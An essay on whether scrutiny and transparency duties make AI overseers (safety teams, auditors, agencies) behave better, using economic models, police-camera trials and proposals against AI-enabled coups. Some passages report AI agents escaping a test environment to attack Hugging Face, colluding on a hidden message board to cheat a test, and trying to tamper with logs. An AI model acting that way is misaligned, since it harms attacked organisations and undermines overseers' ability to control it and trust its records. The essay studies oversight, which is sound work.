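# Does watching the overseers of AI make them behave better?

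## Who oversees AI companies, and how that power can be abused

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking the companies that build AI systems and the people who use those systems, and restraining them when a check finds something dangerous. An overseer is any body with the power to inspect, test, approve or restrict AI developers or their users, including a developer's own safety staff, outside firms and the state. To be effective, an overseer needs access to secrets and some ability to impose consequences on a company. An overseer abuses these powers when it uses them for anything other than their intended purpose.

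One common proposal for curbing such abuse is a transparency duty, a legal or contractual obligation to record specified information or disclose it to the public or a named body. People who study oversight disagree on whether these duties improve conduct. Their effect may well vary by overseer, because overseers differ so much in what they can see and do.

### Developers, auditors and agencies

A developer sees more of its own systems than anyone else. Its safety staff can read a model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons through a task) and scan customers' conversations for signs of misuse. They can also log every tool used by an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps). They don't need permission from outsiders to look, and the company can switch off a model or close a customer's account the same day.

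Having that access does not guarantee using it well. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of some of its agents when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the main part of the attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and July 13, but OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal tool did not flag unusual activity until July 19, and the next day OpenAI found that the intruders were its own agents. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a page on the forum LessWrong, point out that OpenAI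 then deactivated the model that had led the attack and closed it off to research.

OpenAI conceded that it could have acted sooner on some early signals. That is a failure of attention rather than abuse, but an outsider would have trouble telling the two apart, because a monitoring team that misses a break-in leaves much the same record as one that chooses to ignore it.

Auditors and evaluators work from outside the company. An auditor checks a developer's systems or practices against stated criteria and reports the result. An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and some evaluators also act as auditors. Both depend on what the developer shows them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. Apart from what a few new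 laws require, an outside evaluator cannot demand or block anything, so its leverage comes from what it is allowed to publish.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including raw chain of thought. They found that some 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of those agents had joined the attack. But nearly all their data came from a single week, and their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, and whether OpenAI had investigated itself properly.

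Companies can agree to wider access than that. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study, earlier in the year, of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the study, the companies also shared nonpublic information on how they use those models.

Government agencies are the only overseers that can compel a company, and not all of them can. The European Commission enforces the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and its AI Office has held enforcement powers over developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales and order a model off the European market. In October it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal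 investigations could open in December or slip to January. The enforcement powers may not cover either company's incident, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests.

The American counterpart is much weaker. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department unit that tests the most advanced AI models. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British equivalent's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In an order, the president asked companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release. The government's tests of hacking ability are voluntary, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). By September the White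 House had still not published the framework behind the tests.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries and classified auditors by the sources of their independence and access. A company's internal auditors have direct access but serve private interests. Public bodies get access through legal mandates and security clearances, and public scrutiny keeps them independent. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that these types are idealised, but if public scrutiny does have this effect, an agency that works out of public view loses part of what was supposed to make it independent.

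### Leniency, favouritism and misuse of access

The best known abuse is capture, in which an overseer goes easy on a company because it depends on that company or has come to see things the company's way. The standard example is credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Council on Foreign Relations article draws the parallel with AI. The firms that issued securities paid the agencies to grade them, so an agency with strict standards risked losing customers to a more lenient one. Stein and colleagues likewise expect auditors chosen by the companies they audit to be lenient in order to be rehired.

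AI companies can also influence their overseers without paying them. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation, and METR has a standing policy against such payment. But they needed OpenAI's permission to get access, and by one reader's account on LessWrong they used roughly $400,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's expense. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work about researchers who rely on industry infrastructure. Such researchers face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when nobody censors them. Critics on LessWrong saw the same pressure in the OpenAI investigation and refused to call it independent. Their criticism describes the incentives fairly but is less convincing about the result, since the investigators published a good deal that embarrassed OpenAI,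 including attempts by its agents to tamper with logs.

Familiarity, like dependence, can make overseers less willing to criticise a company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access close to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Lilian Edwards, a law professor, who called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, worries about auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks and then have to criticise their friends. But he also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents. It is hard to see an arrangement that fully meets both the need for access and the need for distance.

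Overseers can show favouritism, or punish people for unrelated reasons, without being close to the industry they oversee. In September 1972 John Dean, counsel to President Nixon, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of several hundred people connected with the campaign of Nixon's opponent, George McGovern, and asked him to investigate them. Dean wanted the service to use its lawful power to audit taxes for a reason that had nothing to do with tax. Walters put the list in a safe and did nothing. Officials at an AI agency would have comparable opportunities. Under a plan from Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, companies would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. An official who wished to hurt one developer could do so by testing its model slowly, without having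 to fail it.

Some observers already fear that CAISI will be used politically. Its director lost the job within days of taking it in April, and the successor resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, which the administration attributed to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that politics might shape the centre's decisions, or that it might mute its findings in deference to the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. The critics describe a risk in the chain of command, but they don't show that anyone has altered a result. Evidence of that would be hard to get from a single decision, so someone would have to compare how the agency treated several companies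 in similar positions.

Overseers can also misuse the information they have access to, though the clearest example again comes from outside AI. In September 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, told Senator Charles Grassley of twelve confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance tools. In several of them, staff had spied on partners or former partners. An audit of database queries caught one man who had looked up a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access.

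AI companies' safety teams can read what people confide to a chatbot, and an outside evaluator may know months ahead what a competitor's next model can do. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that a body with early access to every leading company's models would become a prime target for spies. Theft by a foreign service is not abuse by the overseer, but insiders may also be tempted to misuse the same secrets. Public disclosure is an awkward remedy for this kind of abuse because, although a log of who looked at what can expose the culprit, publishing the confidential material would spread the harm.

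### Who guards the guardians?

If a second body checks the first for all of this, it will have access and discretion of its own, and somebody will have to check it too. The Roman satirist Juvenal raised this problem in his sixth satire when he asked, "Sed quis custodiet ipsos custodes?" ("But who will guard the guards themselves?"). He was writing about husbands who set guards over their wives, and he meant that the guards were no more trustworthy than the wives. Plato had taken the opposite view some five centuries earlier in the *Republic*, where Glaucon agrees with Socrates that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

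In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz treats a set of rules as a game in which each player has some legal moves and some illegal ones. The written rules describe only the legal moves, but people play what he calls the "true game", which includes the illegal ones. Enforcement succeeds, in the strong sense, when every player finds each illegal move less attractive than some legal one. Hurwicz concedes that this standard is hard to meet, because someone who would normally obey the law may find honesty a disadvantage when everyone else is cheating.

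Suppose a lenient report brings an auditor $1 million in repeat business, but exposure would cost it $5 million. Honesty then pays only if the chance of exposure is above one in five. A transparency duty is meant to raise that chance, but the chance still depends on whether somebody reads the disclosure and acts on it, and that person faces a similar calculation. Adding another guardian repeats the problem one level up, and Hurwicz notes that the supply of guardians is not usually infinite.

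Hurwicz thinks the chain can still end in several ways. Physical devices can enforce some rules, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials have ethical standards that rule out corruption, and enough power or standing to discourage it in those below them. He calls these officials "intervenors", and Walters, with his safe, seems to be one. Where the top supervisors are elected, voters can vote them out, which gives even a self-interested supervisor a reason to keep subordinates honest.

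The chain of oversight can also form a circle. In an example from Hurwicz, one guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, and a third watches the second, while the first also watches the third. Three guards are enough to ensure that each is watched by another.

Hurwicz adds that the circle works if watching makes the watched person truthful. The argument depends mainly on that condition, since guards who watch each other can also agree to split the treasure. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials broke up the arrangement with a sting operation. Hurwicz attributes this to rational self-interest, since the sting advanced the officials' careers and protected them from possible blame for the corruption.

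AI oversight already forms something like a circle. AI companies supply METR with access and computing resources, METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, and the AI Office can penalise the companies. But these links are mostly ties of dependence, and none gives anyone the job of checking whether METR or the AI Office is honest. In Hurwicz's account, voters could in principle do this, but only as "an aroused public", and they can hardly react to conduct they never hear about.

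### Police cameras as a test

Whether being watched makes overseers behave better is partly a factual question, but AI offers little evidence because its overseers are few and most are new. Policing offers more evidence. Police officers carry weapons and have wide discretion over whom to stop, search or arrest, and for a long time the officer's own report was often the only official account. During the 2010s, many departments had officers wear cameras that recorded their encounters with the public. Researchers measured the effect on officers' conduct in randomized trials, whose results conflict. The comparison with AI is imperfect because an auditor's misconduct takes place in meetings and draft reports, and nobody counts it the way police departments count complaints and uses of force.

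A randomized trial is an experiment in which chance decides who gets the treatment. If a police department gives cameras to volunteers, they may be its calmer officers, who would draw fewer complaints even without cameras. If it sends the cameras to its roughest district, they will look less effective than they are. Assigning cameras by lottery avoids both problems. With enough officers, the groups with and without cameras will be alike on average in age, temper and district, and in things nobody thought to measure. Researchers then compare the two groups. If officers with cameras average 0.8 complaints a year and the others average 1.0, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.2, or a fifth. Chance can also produce a gap, so researchers calculate how often it alone would produce one that large. The more officers in the trial, the smaller the gap that chance can explain.

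This method has two limits when used to test cameras. First, the lottery decides which officers get cameras, but some of them may seldom press record. The comparison normally counts them anyway, so it measures the effect of issuing cameras rather than the effect of being filmed. Second, officers with and without cameras work together. If the cameras also improve the behaviour of officers who don't wear them, the gap between the groups shrinks and the trial understates the cameras' effect.

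## The case that public scrutiny restrains overseers

The idea that officials behave better in public view is much older than the police camera. Its best known defender is the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In the 1780s he designed a prison where an inspector at the centre could see into every cell, but the prisoners could not tell whether he was looking. *Panopticon*, Bentham's series of letters from 1787, applied the same principle to the jailers. The head keeper could watch his subordinates as easily as they watched the prisoners, and members of the public could come in and watch them all. Bentham offered this as an answer to Juvenal's question about who guards the guards.

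Bentham made a similar argument about judges. He held that a judge who sits in public is himself on trial. The News' *Towards open justice* quotes him calling publicity "the keenest spur to exertion, and surest of all guards against improbity". He also held that every other check on unjust judges works only in proportion to publicity. For instance, a higher court can't correct a ruling that it never hears about. But he did not want everything done in the open. In an extract in *"Open and Public" Courts* (2010), a reader from IRPA, an Italian institute of public administration, he provides two private rooms beside the public courtroom, one for witnesses and one for the judge.

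The best known modern version of this argument comes from the science-fiction writer David Brin. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagines two cities where cameras on every lamp post have nearly ended street crime. In one city the pictures go only to the police. In the other, anyone can call up any camera from a wristwatch, including those in police headquarters and in the control room where officers watch the rest. An officer arresting a shoplifter there is careful about procedure because she knows strangers are watching.

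Brin thinks these are the only two options. He argues that cameras get smaller and cheaper every year, and that the rich and the police will have them whatever the law allows. He quotes the novelist Robert Heinlein's line that the chief effect of privacy laws is to "make the bugs smaller". Since the public can't stop powerful people from watching, he concludes, it should insist on watching them in return. In *On Surveillance and Privacy* (2010), he added that he had spent a decade asking privacy campaigners for one case in history where restricting information had kept an elite uninformed for long, and that nobody had offered a major example.

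That challenge is weaker than it sounds. If a law did stop officials from looking, historians would find little evidence of it, and Brin can use the words "for long" to reject most candidates. But the case for watching AI overseers doesn't depend on the challenge. Nobody proposes to stop auditors or safety agencies from looking, because that is their job. The case needs only the other half of Brin's argument, that people with the power to look should themselves be open to view.

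Brin's crime figures also don't show how the police behave when the public watches them, because they come from a town where the cameras sent their pictures straight to the police. He reports that after the English town of King's Lynn installed sixty police cameras, crime in and near the areas they covered fell to a seventieth of its earlier level. He compares the town only with its own past. At most, the drop suggests that people behave better in front of cameras they don't control.

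In his 2008 essay *Privacy and Power*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier objected that mutual exposure is a bad deal for the weaker party. He gives the example of a police officer who demands your identification. With your name, the officer can search databases, open a file on you or put you on a watch list. Learning the officer's name gives you no comparable power. A reader who sided with Brin replied that in a transparent society you could also see every search the officer had run, and report any abuse to superiors or the press. Another reader pointed out that officers could still keep a secret list on paper.

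Schneier nevertheless supports cameras on police officers and laws that open government records and meetings. He argues that forcing government to be open reduces its power advantage over ordinary people, while forcing openness on them increases it. He and Brin therefore agree that overseers should be watched, though they disagree about how much privacy citizens should give up.

### From the act to the penalty

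One of Schneier's examples shows how a record can lead to a penalty. In 2005 New York police arrested seventeen-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting. Crespo secretly recorded his questioning on an MP3 player. The detective, Christopher Perino, later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. When the defence produced the recording, prosecutors reduced their offer from fifteen years in prison to seven, and Perino faced perjury charges.

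For this to happen, somebody had to make a record, the record had to reach people outside the police, and somebody with power over the detective had to act on it. The deterrent facing an overseer who is tempted to abuse its position has the same parts:

*expected penalty = chance that a record exists × chance that the record gets out × chance that someone acts on it × size of the penalty*

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For example, the chance that the record gets out is the share of recorded abuses that outsiders see.

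The auditor in the earlier example gains $1 million from a lenient report and loses $5 million if punished for it. The percentages below are invented.

| Situation | Record exists | Record gets out | Someone acts | Chance of penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reform | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | $500,000 |
| Everything recorded | 100% | 40% | 50% | 20% | $1,000,000 |
| Everything recorded, fewer releases | 100% | 10% | 50% | 5% | $250,000 |
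| Everything recorded, more releases | 100% | 80% | 50% | 40% | $2,000,000 |

Before any reform, an auditor profits from leniency because the expected penalty is half the gain. Recording everything doubles the expected penalty, so the auditor breaks even. But if the auditor controls the records and responds by letting one in ten become public instead of four in ten, the expected penalty drops to $250,000, half of what it was before the recording began. If no records ever became public, even a $5 billion penalty would not deter anyone.

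Reformers therefore gain most by raising whichever chance is lowest. Raising a chance from 10% to 20% doubles the expected penalty, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds only a ninth. The police camera trials offer some evidence about which chance is lowest in practice.

The calculation assumes that an honest auditor has nothing to fear. If a misleading extract could ruin an honest auditor too, the deterrent is only the difference between what honest and dishonest auditors can expect to lose. The calculation also assumes that auditors know how likely they are to be exposed. Perino did not know about the MP3 player, so the recording got him into trouble but had not restrained him.

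Overseers are restrained when they think they are likely to be exposed, and they can think so even when nobody is recording. On his blog, Brin suggests that someone facing an angry police officer should call out to a friend named Larry to keep filming from out of sight, whether or not Larry exists. The officer, much like Bentham's prisoners, can't tell whether anyone is watching. Such a bluff presumably loses its effect once people learn that nothing usually comes of it.

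Public release has an advantage over a complaint to a supervisor because many more people can act on it. Suppose the supervisor acts on half of all complaints. If the record instead goes to a hundred interested readers, each with only a 2% chance of pursuing the matter, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. These numbers are invented too, and the calculation assumes that readers decide independently, so 87% is too high if they leave the work to one another. Even so, the corrupt officials in Hurwicz's example, who could pay off their supervisors, could not bribe every newspaper reader.

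### Restraint without punishment

Scrutiny may also restrain people when nobody has the power to punish them. Brin's example is a crowded restaurant, where diners seldom stare at strangers even though no law forbids it. They refrain partly out of good manners and partly because getting caught would be embarrassing. If a law required paper screens between the tables, he suggests, people could poke holes in them and stare without any risk.

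An official at an AI agency might feel something similar. If she had to publish how long each company's test took and explain every delay, she might not stall a model whose maker she disliked, simply to avoid putting a bad excuse in writing. This works only if she cares what readers think. Diners mostly share the same manners, but an official who answers to a president may feel no shame in front of the president's critics and may even be proud of annoying them.

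Scrutiny can also reward good conduct. Bentham observed, in the extract that IRPA reprints, that people often credit those in authority merely for refraining from harm. Overseers can earn that credit honestly only if outsiders can see what they refrained from. Auditors have a commercial reason to want that credit, since a company that hires an auditor usually wants others to believe the report. A public record of past work would let a strict auditor show that its approval is worth more than a lenient competitor's. The credit-rating agencies give some reason for doubt, however, because publishing their grades did not keep them strict.

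Scrutiny can also help well-meaning overseers find their mistakes. Brin thinks criticism is the only known cure for error, and that leaders hate to hear it. Scientists have made criticism part of their work by trying to disprove each other's theories. OpenAI's failure to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face appears to have been an honest mistake, and penalties do little to prevent mistakes that people don't know they are making. But OpenAI and the outside investigators published accounts of the attack, so other developers can now check whether their own alarms would have gone off.

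### When the overseers can see everything

The argument for scrutiny is hardest to apply where overseers have almost unlimited power to watch people and a good reason to keep secrets. Bostrom (2019), a philosopher then at Oxford, describes such a case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that is extremely likely to devastate civilisation unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating states.

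Suppose someone discovers an easy way to destroy a city using materials found everywhere. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use it and that no threat of punishment would stop them. In a world of eight billion people, that is over 8,000 potential attackers, and the police would have to catch each of them while they were still preparing.

To show what this might take, Bostrom imagines a surveillance system with deliberately Orwellian names. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. Software interprets the pictures and sound, and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global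 output.

Bostrom also provides safeguards against the officers. Software and human supervisors monitor everything they do. In one variation, the software sends an anonymised clip to a hundred randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of them vote to investigate. He also describes "structured transparency", in which the system runs only with the permission of several independent parties, and each official sees only the information a particular decision requires.

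The citizens' vote protects better against officials burying evidence of a real plot than against officials harassing an innocent person. Burying the evidence would require at least ninety-one of the hundred citizens to vote against investigating, while harassment would require only ten votes in favour, although random selection would make even ten hard to arrange. The citizens judge only the person in the clip, not the officer. Bostrom's sketch leaves open whether anyone outside the system would see the records of the officers' conduct. In terms of the penalty chain, the chance that a record exists would be close to 100%, but the chance that it gets out might be close to zero.

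A more basic objection is that the surveillance body would itself become a target for takeover. If it closed off every other route to mass harm, anyone who still wanted to cause such harm, or to rule, would try to get a job inside it. Once in control, they could decide which recordings to keep, who saw them and whether anyone acted on them, so the threat of punishment would not restrain them because they would control every step leading to it.

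Bostrom concedes much of this. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that even after years of lawful use, such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. Bostrom writes that building one and leaving it on standby risks "turnkey totalitarianism". Even a system that was never misused might inspire copies elsewhere without the same safeguards. But he also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. He does not say whether, on balance, anyone should build such a system.

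The most promising reply from supporters of scrutiny is to propose keeping the records, the power to release them and the power to punish in separate hands. A malicious group would then have to take control of several bodies, and outsiders might notice when it took the first. The separation would have to be in place before the surveillance began, because it would do little good after a takeover.

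Scrutiny of this kind need not expose the dangerous technology itself. In the late 1970s Howard Morland published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in an American magazine, *The Progressive*, and argued that secrecy allowed the nuclear establishment to carry on with business as usual. But to hold officials to account, people need to know what the officials do, and they can usually learn that without knowing how to build a bomb.

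### Proposals for AI

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also warns of a takeover from inside in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. AI systems that replaced those people could be loyal to a single leader, openly or in secret, and a few insiders might keep the most capable systems for themselves. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup. Many of them have authority over AI's overseers, since a chief executive is in charge of the company's safety staff and a president of federal agencies.

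Forethought wants AI companies to disclose what their systems can do, including systems they use only internally. It also wants them to disclose who uses the systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power, what rules the systems are trained to follow, and what safeguards exist against a coup. Ideally all of this would be public. Where publication would endanger national security, enable misuse or expose trade secrets, companies would share the information with many of their own employees, government officials, legislators from every major party and expert bodies. The public would get redacted versions of the most sensitive documents. Independent auditors would check that the information was accurate and the redactions appropriate, because whoever makes the redactions controls what gets out. Whistleblower protections would serve as a backstop.

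As in the example of the hundred readers, the more people who know what a company is doing, the more likely it is that one of them notices a problem and intervenes. Forethought adds that disclosure would be hard to withdraw once established, because other powerful people would lose from its withdrawal and could resist. It also expects many people who might attempt a coup to be opportunists, so removing easy chances might prevent most attempts. These are predictions about a kind of coup that has never happened, and Forethought accepts that a determined leader could dismantle many of the protections.

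A later article, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, discusses the state's own use of AI. Companies are poorly placed to police that use, partly because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. Human officials have been a check in the past, as when several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. Forethought argues that if AI systems replace such people, other checks have to take their place.

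Forethought's proposals cover every step between an abuse and a penalty. Agencies would have to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use, and the logs would count as federal records. Campaigners would request them under freedom-of-information law, and national-security whistleblowers would have more freedom to talk to Congress. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to congressional committees or to a body like the court that supervises intelligence surveillance, and Congress's audit office would get more capacity to investigate. Forethought is optimistic about the logs, because AI systems write out much of their reasoning and create records automatically. It is less sure how much outside groups can achieve, since the most important uses may be classified. A court like the surveillance court would also meet in secret, whereas Bentham wanted courts to be open to the public.

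In a letter to President Trump on September 9, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations made the more modest request that he publish the framework behind the government's tests of AI models. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right.

The signatories argue that the framework gives the government first access to extremely powerful technology, and with it the power to deny or restrict the public's access. They say an agency with that much power should tell the public its standards, requirements, structure and operational details, although they accept that confidentiality or national security may justify withholding some parts. They also think secrecy favours the largest companies. If only those companies see the framework, smaller developers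 and those that release their models openly are at a disadvantage, and the large companies may find it easier to capture the regulator. Congress also needs to know what the administration is already doing, because it is considering its own AI laws.

The signatories may overstate the government's power, since the tests are voluntary. But their request addresses a real gap, because nobody can recognise favouritism without knowing the normal procedure. If the framework set a deadline for each test, a developer could cite it to show that a wait of several weeks was unusual. A complete record of the wait would not show that on its own. The letter gives no evidence that the government has favoured any company, and publishing the framework would not reveal any without records of individual tests, which the signatories did not request.

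## The case that scrutiny changes appearances more than conduct

If the White House published its testing framework, outsiders could check whether officials were following the normal procedure. Sceptics about transparency doubt that outsiders would learn much from this. They argue that people under scrutiny put their effort into what the audience can see, and that an overseer can follow every visible step while doing the job badly. Some go further and argue that scrutiny can make an honest overseer less honest.

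### The expert who hides a finding

The standard economic argument for openness is that an employer who can tie a worker's pay to what it observes never loses by observing more, as Bengt Holmström showed in 1979. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), Andrea Prat considers experts who work for their reputation instead. An adviser may earn the same this year whatever she recommends, but she wants to look competent so that someone hires her again.

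In Prat's model, the world is in one of two states, and an expert gets a private hint about which. She then chooses one of two actions, and the action succeeds if it matches the state. Able experts get more reliable hints, but no expert knows how able she is. Prat asks when an employer does better by seeing only whether the action succeeded, and not the action itself.

Suppose that evaluators test AI models for a hidden dangerous capability and report each model as safe or dangerous. Half the models have the capability. Half the evaluators are strong and half are weak. A strong evaluator always recognises a safe model, but dangerous models behave in unfamiliar ways, so her test catches only half of them. A weak evaluator's test is no better than a coin toss on any model. The numbers come from an example of Prat's that has nothing to do with AI. Over 800 tests, they give these findings:

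| Test result | Strong evaluators | Weak evaluators | Share of results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Dangerous | 100 | 200 | 67% |

A finding of danger is right two times in three, so anyone deciding whether to release the model would want to hear it. But only a third of these findings come from strong evaluators, because weak ones raise so many false alarms. If every evaluator reported honestly, and people later learned the truth about each model, they would judge the chance that an evaluator was strong as follows:

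| Report | Model proves safe | Model proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 67% | 50% |
| "Dangerous" | 0% | 50% |

An evaluator who reports "safe" never looks worse than one who reports "dangerous", and sometimes looks much better. If she cares only about her reputation, she will report "safe" even when her test found danger. Once every evaluator does this, the reports are right only half the time, and nobody can tell the strong evaluators from the weak.

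Now suppose that people see only whether each report proved right. If evaluators report honestly, 500 of the 800 reports are right. Strong evaluators write 60% of the right reports but only a third of the wrong ones. (Prat gives two-fifths for the last figure, which looks like a mistake.) An evaluator now looks most able when her report proves right, so she reports what she found, and accuracy rises from 50% to 62.5%.

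This argument supports secrecy only in some cases. Prat thinks that seeing results helps, and that seeing actions does harm only when one finding makes the expert look much better than the other. If strong evaluators could catch at least three-quarters of the dangerous models, they would report honestly even under full disclosure, and disclosure would help clients pick the better evaluators. AI testing may not have reached that point, since its methods are new and a strange result can easily come from a bug in the test.

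Prat also finds that people are more tempted to conform when results are hard to see, because only the fear of failure deters them. In the example, if nobody ever learned the truth about the models, readers would put the chance that an evaluator was strong at one in three if she reported danger and three in five if she reported safety. AI evaluators often face this problem. If a company withholds a model because of a warning, the public may never find out whether the warning was right.

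Evidence from real institutions offers limited support for the model. Prat notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom-of-information law, does not let citizens see the papers behind a decision until officials carry it out. He also cites a finding that American pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds, even though professional investors watched the pension funds' strategies more closely. That fits his prediction, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

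The remedy is also hard to apply to AI. Whoever decides on a model's release has to read the evaluator's report, so the evaluator can't hide her verdict from everyone whose opinion matters to her. An agency could read the reports in confidence and publish only how often each evaluator proved right, but she would still want to impress the agency. Prat's model also leaves out bribery and favouritism. Disclosure might still deter auditors from going easy on a company to be rehired, even if it also tempts honest auditors to give safe verdicts.

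### Paperwork that protects its author

The expert in Prat's model misreports one finding, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that scrutiny can distort a whole profession's work. She writes about Britain's public services, where governments had spent two decades adding targets, inspections and league tables. Doctors, teachers and police officers responded by compiling evidence to protect themselves against complaints, including far-fetched ones, which left less time for patients, pupils and crimes. She says the police had to prepare each case so elaborately that they brought fewer criminals to court.

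People also write less frankly when they expect strangers to read their words. O'Neill observes that those who know their words will become public "may massage the truth", and that head teachers and employers write bland, uninformative references. The US Supreme Court made a similar point in 1974, when it accepted that presidents have some right to confidential advice. It said that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". The court still ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes.

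An AI company's safety staff could react the same way. If they expected outsiders to read their risk assessments, they might raise their worst worries in conversation instead of writing them down. The published assessment would then look complete, and an auditor who relied on it would know less than before. This may be one reason Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, cares more about access to people than to documents.

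In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gives a medical example. Many patients sign consent forms they can't understand. The form is meant to show that the doctor respected the patient's choice, yet it can be in order even when the patient has understood nothing. The signature protects the doctor from liability, but a simpler, honest explanation might earn more trust, even though it wouldn't meet the official standard.

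The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) describes a similar substitution in British universities, where auditors looked less at the education of students than at the institution's provision for it. They could easily inspect a university's procedures for reviewing its courses, but finding out what the students had learned would have taken much longer. An auditor of an AI company faces the same temptation, because it is easy to confirm that a safety committee met before a release and hard to judge whether it asked the right questions.

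O'Neill's evidence is less convincing than her examples. She points out that reported trust in public services fell while accountability grew, and suspects that people have chosen the wrong remedy. But in the same lectures she argues that polls are a poor guide to whom people trust. Even a real fall in trust would not show that professionals had behaved worse, since better records can reveal misconduct that used to stay hidden. By 2009 she was calling for research on whether particular systems improve conduct, which she said would be far harder than conducting another poll.

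She still wants professionals to be accountable, by explaining their work to independent people who have the time and experience to assess it. This is more demanding than publication, because someone has to find and pay those people.

The media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raise related doubts about software in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), which lists ten limits of transparency as a route to accountability. These include that people can look inside a system without understanding it, that an organisation can release so much material that the important parts are hard to find, and that a system may change after someone has inspected it. Ananny and Crawford add that exposure achieves little unless somebody has the power and the ability to act on it. They would rather hold whole arrangements of people and machines to account than only inspect the code.

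These limits apply to overseers as well as to software. If an AI agency published a million lines of test logs, few readers could tell a careless test from a careful one. The logs might also omit the most important decision, such as an official's choice not to run a test.

### Disclosure as a decoy

Disclosure doesn't deter anyone if nobody acts on it. Some critics think such disclosure is worse than useless, because people who see the records coming out may assume that somebody is dealing with what they reveal and stop pressing for stronger measures.

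In *The New Transparency*, Brucato (2015) studied cop watchers, activists who film American police stops to record and deter violence. He argues that the police as an institution have proved resilient even though far more people can now see their violence, and he disputes the assumption that visibility leads to reform. He traces that assumption to Enlightenment thinkers, who held that officials earned legitimacy by letting the public see them obey the rules. If officials do earn legitimacy this way, an institution has a motive to appear accountable whether or not it changes anything else.

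But Brucato concentrates on what activists say and believe, and does not measure how officers act when filmed. A police department can survive a scandal while its officers become more careful. The sceptics have better evidence in some randomized trials of body-worn cameras, which found no clear change in officers' conduct.

Audits can also draw attention away from a company's conduct. The accounting scholar Michael Power, who coined the phrase "audit explosion" for the spread of auditing beyond finance, called audits "rituals of verification". An audit that is only a ritual can reassure people without uncovering anything, which is especially convenient for a company that helped design it.

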